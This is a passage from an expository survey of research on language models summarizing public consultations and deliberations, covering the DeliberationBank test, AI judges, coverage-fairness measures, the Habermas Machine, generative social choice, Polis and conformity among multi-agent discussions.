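Scassa credits the department for publishing the responses and the task force's reports at once. Critics would otherwise have had to file requests for them and wait.

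### British consultations and the duty to consider responses

The British government has built an AI tool called Consult for the same job. A language model proposes themes for each question, officials check and edit the list, and the model then assigns the responses to themes. In 2025, the Scottish government became the first to use it, for a consultation on cosmetic procedures that received more than 2,000 responses. The British government said the results were nearly identical to those of officials who did the work by hand.

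Overall agreement of this kind is a poor test for rare themes. Suppose 20 of 2,000 responses raise a particular objection. A tool that misses all 20 still matches the officials' coding of that objection for 99% of the responses, and the ranking of the main themes does not change. Canada's 90% target has the same weakness. If ISED's system had misfiled all 193 submissions from the group that distrusted technology and oversight but correctly sorted the other 2,564 on trust, its success rate would have been 93%. A useful evaluation would report the share of relevant responses the tool found for each rare theme.

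In Britain, omitting a rare point can also become a legal problem. In a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, the High Court accepted four requirements for a fair consultation, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. The authority must consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

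A minister does not have to read every response to meet the last requirement. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers rely on briefings from officials. But the briefing has to contain whatever the minister is legally bound to consider, and a minister cannot take account of a point officials left out.

This legal test and the coverage score can give opposite results. Suppose a council consults on a new bus route and one of 5,000 residents points out that the route crosses a bridge too weak to carry a bus. Leaving that response out of the summary would barely change its average coverage, but the council would decide without the most important fact in the file. If 500 residents write that they prefer a quiet street to a bus, their number matters, as it did for the farmers who wanted the reservoir kept full. A summarizer therefore has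 to search for individual responses that report an important fact, as well as count how many people share a preference.

Both jobs are easier if officials can trace a claim in the summary to the submissions behind it. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for this purpose, which extracts evidence from individual submissions and displays it in a dashboard. Its developers applied it to the European Union's consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act, where 94.1% of the submissions were short answers typed into a web form and the rest included longer attachments. Short submissions scored lower in the Canadian audit, so officials who use such a system have reason to check whether it finds objections in the web forms as reliably as in the attachments. To measure how many it misses, they would need a set of submissions in which people have already marked the minority views.

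## A controlled test of language models as summarizers of opinion

Mahajan's audit of the Canadian consultation covered two finished passages that models and officials had produced together, and it measured text similarity instead of asking people whether the passages represented them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a controlled test that gives many models the same opinions, leaves out human editors and collects people's own ratings of the results. The test uses a dataset called DeliberationBank.

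### From 3,000 opinions to a trained judge

The researchers chose ten questions about public issues. Five asked people to take a side, for example on whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as "How has AI changed your life?" For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000 opinions.

Five models then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions, which varied in size. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5. They rated how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

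Recruiting new raters for every summary would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model on 3,600 of these human judgments. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, this judge predicts the person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used it to score summaries that 18 models wrote from sets of 10 to 300 opinions.

The average scores ranged from 0.550 for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then leveled off. The prompt was for "an overall summary of the comments," with no mention of disagreement or minority views, so the results show what models do without instructions to look for dissent.

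### Two kinds of minority

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought most Americans held a different opinion. They treated those who answered yes as a self-described minority and compared them with everyone else, including people who were not sure.

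They also looked for statements that were statistical outliers. As in the Canadian audit, a model turned each statement into an embedding. An algorithm called the local outlier factor then found the 20 statements closest to each one and measured how far away they were. It did the same for each of those neighbors and compared the results. For example, if a statement is typically 0.6 from its neighbors and they are only 0.3 from theirs (invented figures), its surroundings are about half as crowded as theirs, and its factor is about 2. A statement whose surroundings are as crowded as its neighbors' has a factor of about 1. The comparison is local, so a statement does not become an outlier just because people discuss its topic in many different ways.

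For tariffs, the researchers ran the algorithm separately on positive, negative and neutral opinions. For AI, they first sorted the statements into eight topics. In each group, they classified roughly 10% of the statements, those with the highest factors, as outliers.

Both minorities scored lower than other people on how well the summaries represented them. On tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08 for the self-described minority with some models, and averaged 0.03 for outliers. On AI, the gaps were about 0.02 for the self-described minority and 0.04 for outliers. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the outliers had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002. When the outlier test was repeated on all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models.

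The two minorities were mostly different people, with less than 10% of those in at least one belonging to both. The published overlap figures imply that on tariffs about 18 of the 1,000 people were in both groups, whereas about 12 would be expected if membership in the two were unrelated. One person who felt outnumbered had written only that the effect of tariffs was unclear and more data was needed, which many others also thought. An outlier who expected tariffs to restart conversations about race and another who used AI for help with fermenting kombucha did not think their opinions were unusual.

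A minority view usually means a position held by fewer of the sources, and neither group quite fits that definition. People who described themselves as in the minority were guessing about national opinion and had not seen the other answers. The researchers looked for outliers within each side of the tariff question, so someone on the smaller side who gave its usual reasons would not count as one. They had recorded everyone's stance, so they could have tested the usual kind of minority by comparing supporters of the tariffs with opponents.

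The outliers are closer to the two engineers who saw water seeping under the dam, since an unusual reason or experience sets them apart. But an algorithm that looks for unusual text can't distinguish an important observation like the engineers' from a mention of kombucha, which a summary for policymakers can safely omit.

### How much the gaps mean

The gaps are small. The researchers converted the judge's ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of 0.25 to 0.75, leaving room at both ends for the comparisons between summaries, so one point on the original scale is worth 0.125. The average gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the original 5-point scale, and the largest gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points.

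An average gap also can't show whether a summary dropped a view or only shortened it. A gap of 0.04 could mean that every minority statement scored 0.04 lower because the summary covered it more briefly. It could also mean that nine in ten minority statements scored as well as anyone else's while the tenth fell from 0.65 to 0.25, which is like a rating falling from 4.2 to 1. A decision maker would hardly notice the first kind of loss, but the second could leave the seepage out of the summary. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking separately how many rare positions a text includes, because an aggregate score can hide omissions.

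Even a perfect summary might produce some gap. If it accurately reports that 80% of people opposed the tariffs and 20% supported them, and gives both sides' reasons, a supporter may still feel that the text as a whole does not reflect her perspective. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a related benchmark. The original instructions had an AI judge estimate whether a user would feel that an entire response represented her view. The revised instructions give credit if the response includes her view among others. Asking DeliberationBank's raters both questions would show how much of the gap comes from summaries omitting raters' views and how much from those views being outnumbered.

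The random groups rule out the minorities' smaller size as the cause of the gap, but not differences in how people write. The researchers found that self-described minorities often expressed themselves with less confidence or clarity, and any summarizer would have trouble reflecting a vague statement. A better control would be equally vague statements by people who thought they were in the majority.

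The test provides good evidence that models reflect unusual statements a little less well than common ones, but much weaker evidence that they leave out minority positions.

### How reliable AI judges are

The size of the gaps also depends on the trained judge, whose scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, and 0 no relationship). On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation for representation fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The minority tests used questions the judge had been trained on, but outliers are unlike most of the opinions in that training. The judge's scores for them could have hidden part of a real gap if they drifted toward the middle of the scale, or exaggerated it if unusual wording lowered them. The researchers could check by asking the people who wrote the outlying statements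 to rate the summaries.

General-purpose models were worse judges. None reached a correlation of 0.4 with people's ratings on any of the four qualities when given the same instructions as the human raters. Their best correlations for representation were around 0.30 to 0.35, and at 0.35 a model's scores account for only about 12% of the variation in people's ratings. Showing GPT-5 five worked examples raised its correlation for representation to 0.37. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the human ratings, because only one person rated each item and no judge could predict that person's passing moods or mistakes. Still, an official who asks a chatbot whether a summary represents the respondents should not put much trust in the answer.

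Models do better on narrower questions. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) used 370 summaries of political articles, each built to contain a known share of its article's main points. A small model scored how much of the article's main arguments each summary captured, and its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the true share. But the scores identified the more complete of two summaries of the same article only 74% of the time. Asking about a specific objection therefore seems a better way to check whether a report omits it than asking how representative the report is.

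An AI judge's correlation with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared an AI judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings by three experts and by five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Both panels had the same instructions, and Narayanan could not determine why they differed.

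These raters assessed qualities such as coherence and relevance, not whether a summary reflected their own views. If a company advertises that its judge agrees closely with experts, that agreement does not show that the judge can predict whether farmers or patients will feel represented.

A judge's stated score can also be less accurate than the information inside the model, and a user who sees only the score would not know this. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the same news summaries. Agreement with experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance, but negative on fluency. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations usually predicted the experts' ratings better than the models' own scores did, and their agreement with experts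 on fluency was clearly positive. Part of the problem may have been the instructions, which told the judges to look for formatting errors in summaries that were entirely in lowercase.

### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

If researchers know which side each source is on, they can measure how a summary treats the two sides without asking a judge for an overall rating. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed two such measures in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. Both split a summary into simple sentences. A model then estimates the probability that a source supports each sentence, and the average of these probabilities is that source's coverage. Unlike the embeddings in the Canadian audit, this method can distinguish a claim from its opposite, because a source that supports one does not support the other.

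Equal Coverage compares how well one summary covers each group. Suppose the eight engineers who expect the dam to hold have an average coverage of 0.50, and the two who saw seepage have 0.25 (invented figures). The average for all ten is 0.45. The first group is 0.05 above this average and the second is 0.20 below it. The Equal Coverage value is the average of these two differences, (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125. Lower values are fairer, and 0 means that both groups have the same coverage.

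Coverage Parity measures whether summaries consistently favor the same side. Suppose the same model summarizes another panel with the same split, but the majority of eight has a coverage of 0.40 and the minority of two has 0.65. The average is still 0.45 and the Equal Coverage value is still 0.125, but the summary now favors the minority. Over the two summaries, the majority's differences of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel out, and so do the minority's differences of −0.20 and +0.20, so Coverage Parity is 0. If both summaries had favored the majority by the same amount, it would have been 0.125. A ministry that commissions hundreds of summaries should care about Coverage Parity, but the director of the water authority is making one decision, and an opposite error in another summary does not help her.

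A perfect Equal Coverage score of 0 does not guarantee a good summary. If all eight reassuring engineers support one sentence of a two-sentence summary and both worried engineers support the other, each group has a coverage of 0.50. The score is then 0, even though a fifth of the engineers received half of the text. Equal space may be right for the dam, but it could create false balance for a panel that split 97 to 3. A summary that no source supports also scores 0, because all the groups are equally uncovered. A sentence such as "two of ten engineers reported seepage" is difficult to score, since neither engineer's report establishes the count.

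Li and colleagues tested how 13 models summarized product reviews, tweets and news articles. The newest models were from 2024 and included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. Most of the 13 models gave too much coverage to negative reviews. All of them favored left-leaning tweets, but most favored right-leaning news articles.

Almost all the models also gave extra coverage to the majority opinion in the reviews they received. For example, in sets with mostly negative reviews, Llama 3.1 70B gave positive reviews 0.077 less coverage than the average review. This supports the worry about minority positions more directly than DeliberationBank's outliers do, though the models are older and each set had only eight short reviews.

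Summaries made of randomly chosen sentences had Equal Coverage values at least as good as the models' on all five datasets, but that does not make them better summaries. A random sentence may reflect only the source it came from, in which case coverage is low for every group and can differ only slightly between groups.

Li and colleagues selected 25 summaries on which Equal Coverage disagreed with an older measure, which compares each side's share of the summary with its share of the sources. Human raters agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 of them. The sample is small, and the researchers could not check how accurately their model estimated support in reviews and tweets.

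Larger models were generally fairer within several of the model families in that study. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on news from the left, center and right and found that medium-sized models often did better than the largest ones. The two studies used different measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The models in the 2026 paper also gave too little space to centrist views, which could make a disagreement look more polarized than it is.

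### Debates in the European Parliament

A summary of a debate should also make clear who said what. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. They chose this period because the parliament later stopped translating its transcripts.

The researchers scored each summary by having a separate model reconstruct each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals from it, then measuring how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech. They illustrate the advantage of scoring speakers individually with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls this a waste of money. When a summary swaps the two men's opinions, an ordinary similarity score for the whole summary falls only from 0.79 to 0.72, while the average score for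 individual speakers falls from 0.77 to 0.50. Three experts checked 30 of the model's reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate and complete.

A speech's place in the debate had a large effect. The table shows the expected match for the first speech, one in the middle and the last, calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' published regression coefficients for ordinary one-step summaries.

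| Model | First speech | Middle | Last speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 was the least sensitive to order. The two smallest models ignored many of the speakers in the middle altogether. Having the models summarize each speech separately first significantly reduced the effect of order, but telling them to give equal attention to all speakers did not.

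DeliberationBank, by contrast, found no consistent effect of order when two models summarized 500 or 1,000 comments. Differences in scoring probably explain much of the discrepancy. If a comment in the middle of the list repeats an earlier one, a summary can represent it well even if the model overlooked it. In the parliamentary study, a speaker gets credit only if the summary attributes the point to her. Order may therefore affect whether a summary includes a point that only one speaker raises, but it is less likely to affect an argument that many people make.

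Language mattered too, though less than order. Summaries tended to match speeches less well when the speaker used a language with less text available online, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations. The translators often worked through a third language, which may have lost some details. The scoring model may also be less accurate in these languages, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the summaries.

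After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-center speakers had said. Phi-4's summaries showed the same pattern once the researchers used a different method to reduce the effect of order. The main problem was that summaries left out what speakers said, rather than misrepresenting it. The largest group in the parliament was the center-right European People's Party, so this was not simply a majority crowding out a minority.

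### Evidence on newer systems

The newest models in the DeliberationBank test were GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, all from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026. The gap for outliers was nearly the same in all 18 models, from tiny ones to the best then available, so greater capability alone may not remove it. Newer models may well be more reliable, though, at following an instruction to report dissent.

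The most relevant recent evidence comes from a study of Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes Reddit discussions. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked the tool 10,000 questions, three times each. It strongly favored already prominent comments, formal language and direct advice. It was less likely to select personal experiences, and its answers used far fewer words such as "I" and "my" than the source comments.

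The audit did not test minority opinions directly. But Reddit's users make comments prominent by voting for them, so a tool that favors prominent comments will probably miss many unpopular views before it starts writing. Changing the prompt for the final summary would not bring those views back. The loss of personal language also matters, because when "I saw water under the east side" becomes "seepage can be a concern," the reader no longer knows that there is a witness to question.

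*DOCKET* (2026) came close to testing whether a model could supply an agency with the missing views from its own knowledge. It asked models how proposed US regulations should change and compared their answers with real public comments. The models mostly made the same claims as government and industry commenters and rarely included those of labor unions, advocates or individuals. Telling the models to write as a particular kind of person did not change this.

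## The Habermas Machine: group statements and the weight of a minority

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to write a statement that a divided group can endorse, collects the members' criticisms and revises the statement. The people whose opinions went into the DeliberationBank summaries had no such chance to correct them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who emphasized the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

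### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a group of up to five people writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
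3. A second model, called the reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs this simulated election four times, with new candidates each time.
5. The members rank the four winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group statement.
6. Each member writes a critique of the statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first statement to write revised candidates, and the members rank these too.
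7. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. If one candidate would beat every other head-to-head, it wins. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly groups endorsed the result.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, as Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. The lead is modest, and the mediators were people playing that role in an experiment, but the machine produced each statement in seconds rather than the several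 minutes they needed. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers found similar results in a demographically representative sample.

The members of a group never meet or talk to each other, which removes much of the pressure that Asch's students faced. In surveys afterward, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. But people who never meet have little opportunity to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

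### What changed in the second round

The researchers also measured how much the minority in each group influenced the statement. They divided the members by whether they initially agreed or disagreed with a position on the topic. They computed an embedding of each opinion and of the winning statement, then used a regression to express the statement's embedding as a mixture of the opinions' embeddings. In a group that split four to one, the lone member's opinion would make up about a fifth of the mixture if influence were proportional.

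The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more than a proportional weight.

Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* gives a likely explanation. A first statement that represents everyone in proportion mostly reflects the majority, so the minority has more to criticize, and the revision responds to those criticisms. As an invented example, suppose each of four majority members has a 20% chance of requesting a substantial change, and the lone dissenter has a 90% chance. The majority would make 0.8 requests on average and the dissenter 0.9, so the dissenter would make just over half of the requests despite being one fifth of the group. A model that treats all requests equally would then move the text toward the dissenter.

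If this explanation is right, a summarizer can strengthen a minority's position without knowing in advance who is in the minority, just by showing everyone the draft and using their replies. Supreme Court justices do something similar when they circulate drafts. But the people who receive a draft have to notice what is missing, and the State Department's analysts failed to do so when their objection about uranium was moved to an annex. The Habermas Machine makes such an oversight less likely by asking each member directly for a critique of one short text.

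Like the Canadian audit, this measurement can fail to distinguish subject from stance. A revised statement that discusses the minority's objection and rejects it could still score as closer to the minority's opinion. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often consists of new ideas that are not a mixture of the original ones. The result is also an average, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not guarantee the minority any influence in a particular group.

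Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that the revised statements included the minority's critiques, but participants' own views were more likely to shift toward the majority. Some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument they had not heard before. Whatever the reason, an official who polled the group only at the end would find fewer dissenters than there had been at the start. Keeping the original opinions with the final statement would let the official see whose views had changed.

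Giving critiques extra influence also gives participants an incentive to exaggerate. The system relies on them to state their views sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

### The objection to aiming at agreement

Several critics object to the machine's goal, even if it weights opinions fairly. Volpe, as summarized by Zaghouani, argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Volpe also says that Habermas himself did not hold that deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of what to optimize, the training data and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such systems can take the politics out of political questions.

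These critics agree that endorsement of a statement is not enough to show that the deliberation was good, and that participants should also be able to trace how the system used their words and challenge the result. This matters even more when the decision maker was not in the group. Suppose that five people endorse the sentence "We believe that young people deserve a greater say in politics." Three of them want to lower the voting age and two want better civics lessons instead. All five may sincerely accept the sentence, but a minister who reads it will not learn that they disagree about lowering the voting age. Negotiated texts like the climate panel's summaries carry a similar risk, though governments there can ask for a footnote.

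Tessler and colleagues respond that common ground can take several forms. It can be a statement of shared beliefs, as in the 2024 experiments, or a clarification such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. People might also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with its content. They add that AI should support discussion and not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement.

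This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such a system must hide disagreement, but a new prompt would probably not be enough. The researchers trained the statement-writing model on examples that participants had rated highly, and the reward model on participants' rankings. If people prefer a warm statement of shared values to a list of what divides them, the list will lose the simulated election even when the first model writes it. The designers would also have to change what participants vote on, for example by asking which statement describes the group most accurately.

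Designers could also change how the system scores the candidate statements. Zaghouani proposes adding points for covering the main groups and minority views, and subtracting points for "erasure", the omission of important critiques. In an invented example, one statement scores 0.80 for endorsement and 0.60 for erasure, while another scores 0.70 and 0.10. The first wins on endorsement alone, but if the designers subtract half of each erasure score, the second wins by 0.65 to 0.50. Each candidate would also need a line naming the conflicts that remain unresolved. Zaghouani offers this as a design for others to test, and recommends that participants' representatives help set limits on the weights before the discussion begins.

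Not all newer systems have moved in this direction. Habermolt, a public website described by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *HABERMOLT*, has AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users but still uses the Schulze method to choose one consensus statement. Its developers want a position a group can act on. They compared ten ways of producing such a statement across ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something specific enough to use.

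### Larger groups

The 2024 experiments used groups small enough for a human mediator to handle. Tessler and colleagues warn that with a thousand people, a system that seeks endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find than in a single summary of a thousand opinions.

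This design repeats the problem of successive summaries. If 5% of the participants hold a view and the organizers assign seats at random, about 60 of the 100 tables will have nobody who holds it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Most of the others will have only one such person. Even if that person gets a fair tenth of the weight in their table's statement, most of the statements going into the next round won't mention the view. Critiques could bring it back at the tables where someone holds it, but someone reading only the final statement could not tell whether that had happened.

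### A veto for minorities

Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee that would hold in every group. They object that the Schulze method can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. If three members of a group of five mildly prefer a statement that the other two find intolerable, that statement will beat the alternatives by three votes to two.

Their alternative is the proportional veto core, a concept that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it. The smaller the coalition, the larger that share has to be:

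share of statements they all prefer > 1 − (coalition's size / group's size)

Two members of a group of five make up 40% of it, so they can block a candidate statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. With 16 candidates, that means at least ten. If both rank the same six at the bottom, they can block all six, whatever the other three members want. A single member must prefer at least 13 candidates to a statement to block it, and so can block only the bottom three. These vetoes never eliminate every statement, so the group still gets a result.

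The strength of the veto depends on which candidates the model writes. If all 16 are variations on the majority's position, the two members can block the worst six but will still get one of the others. The candidates therefore have to come from a source that the participants consider fair. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, and real groups could behave differently. In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did poorly by this standard, while statements that language models wrote to find common ground usually did well.

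A veto also protects a minority only from the statements it likes least, and does not show the reader the minority's own position.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that everyone share a single statement. Its method produces a set of statements, which may contradict each other, and selects them much as one would elect a committee. With n people and k statements, each statement should represent about n/k people.

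Their guarantee covers every group of at least n/k people who would all rate some possible statement at or above a given level. The method must match at least one member of that group to a statement in the set that he or she rates at least that highly. It therefore cannot ignore the whole group, but some members may still be dissatisfied.

To meet the guarantee, the method looks for n/k people and a statement that makes the least satisfied of them as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the set, removes those people and repeats the search among the rest. With 1,000 people and five statements, each round removes 200 people, so the guarantee covers only groups of at least 200, or 20% of the total. A 5% minority has 50 members and no guarantee until the set contains 20 statements. It may still get a statement in a smaller set, but its members may instead be grouped with others whom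 the statement mostly suits.

In August 2024 the researchers tried the method on abortion. They surveyed 100 US residents, then used GPT-4o to write candidate statements and predict how each resident would rate them. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

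The researchers also looked for groups whose members all rated another statement above the one the set assigned them. The largest they found had five people, who all gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in every case. Five people out of 100 are far below the threshold of 20, so the set could leave them out without violating the guarantee. The search covered only a few alternative statements and may have missed other groups.

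For comparison, the researchers used a single prompt to give GPT-4o all the opinions and ask for five statements. The result was nearly as popular, and 78 people gave it one of the top two ratings, but the largest group it failed had nine people. Summaries with high average ratings can therefore still differ in how they treat small groups.

Counting statements has another weakness. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a reader who sees one sentence for each opinion will think the group is evenly divided. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, use this example to argue for dividing the text by length. Under their rule, a group that makes up a tenth of the participants controls a tenth of the words. In one of their tests, 80 people shared 160 words, or two words each. Four people who agreed, 5% of the total, could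 therefore claim eight words, which is enough to state a position but hardly enough to give a reason for it.

The follow-up compared this method with a single GPT-4o prompt on three sets of drug reviews and one public consultation. The researchers sampled alternative statements and counted how many revealed a group that deserved better representation. The share was 5% for the new method and 13% for the single prompt in the consultation, and 19% and 65% in one set of drug reviews. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, so the results still need a test with real readers.

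In both studies, GPT-4o was much better at writing a statement for people who agreed than at working out which people agreed. The researchers therefore used separate clustering methods to find the groups and asked the model only to write each group's statement. Newer models may be better at both tasks, but dividing the work also lets someone check the groups before reading the statements.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support suits disagreements about values better than questions of fact, because it ignores the quality of the evidence. If two or three statements summarized the views of the ten engineers, the two who saw water seeping under the dam would not be guaranteed a statement, because a group of two in ten is guaranteed one only when there are at least five.

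### Polis

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan and Australia have used for national policymaking, also shows several views at once. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then reports which statements represent each group and which have support across all groups. An official can see both the common ground and the main divisions without a language model having to write a single text for everyone. Boehmer and colleagues' test also used a Polis consultation, which was about improvements to Bowling Green, Kentucky.

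Polis does not give small minorities the same kind of guarantee as a proportional set of statements. It measures agreement across the groups it identifies, so people who are too few or too scattered to form their own group can be absorbed into a larger one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes preserving minority perspectives while clustering thousands of opinions as an unsolved challenge. Votes on short statements also reveal little about people's reasons. The resident who knew about the weak bridge would appear on the map with everyone else who voted against the bus route, and an official would have to read the comments to learn the resident's reason.

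## AI agents that stop disagreeing before the summary is written

The Habermas Machine works on opinions that people wrote beforehand. In a multi-agent system, language-model agents answer a question themselves, discuss it and combine their answers into one output. Developers hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes. But if the agents drop their disagreements during the discussion, the final round is unanimous and the summarizer may have no dissent to preserve.

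### A replay of 100 human discussions

Shao compared agents with people using a public collection of text chats in which small groups tried to solve the Wason selection task. In this puzzle, people see four cards, each showing a letter or a number, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The correct choice for this rule is the vowels and the odd numbers, because only those cards could break it. Everyone recorded an answer before the discussion.

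Shao created one agent for each participant in 100 of these groups. Each agent received that person's first answer, the cards and the rule, but not the correct answer or anyone else's. It could speak or pass in each round, and had to give a final answer. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, either in chat mode or in a reasoning mode that works through the problem before replying. The table shows how often every member of a group ended with exactly the same answer.

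| Groups compared | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| All 100 groups, reworded puzzle | Not tested | 80.0% | 98.7% |

The first row exaggerates the difference between people and agents. For people, it uses the last selection that the chat software recorded, and about a fifth of them never wrote a message. If a silent person's old selection differed from everyone else's, the group counted as divided even if that person had come to agree. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, the gap falls from 62 to 34 percentage points for chat mode and from 72 to 44 for reasoning mode. Comparing the agents with the answers people submitted, in 98 groups, gives almost the same gaps. Shao adopted both comparisons after seeing the results, and the 45 groups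 were small, averaging about three members. Still, the two comparisons reduce different flaws in the data, and their gaps differ by at most half a percentage point.

The agents reached this level of agreement even though they had instructions to defend their starting answers, and those instructions repeated the answers every turn. Without such instructions, 98.7% of chat-mode groups and all reasoning-mode groups agreed fully.

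Shao also stopped the agents from seeing each other's messages to test how much of their agreement came from discussion. Only 31% of chat-mode groups agreed on an answer without the messages, compared with 87% with them. Discussion also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32%. Reasoning-mode groups agreed 91% of the time without seeing messages, always on the correct answer. Most of their agreement therefore came from solving the same puzzle in the same way.

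The models may have seen this famous puzzle in training, so Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" and kept the logic the same. Reasoning-mode groups still nearly always agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. A reader who saw only their final answers would have had no warning of the error. Shao did not test this version with the messages hidden, so the agents may have made the same mistake separately instead of talking each other into it.

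Shao used agents to replay five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents moved away from their assigned opinions less readily than the students had from theirs. With only 20 students, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that agents always agree too easily.

### When a correct minority can grow

Giving up a dissent does little harm if the majority is right. Mansuri and colleagues developed a mathematical model of the more worrying case, in which most of the group starts out wrong and a few members are right. Each agent has a private answer and states a public one, and the others see only the public answers. When the majority of the answers an agent sees differ from its private answer, the agent can respond in two ways:

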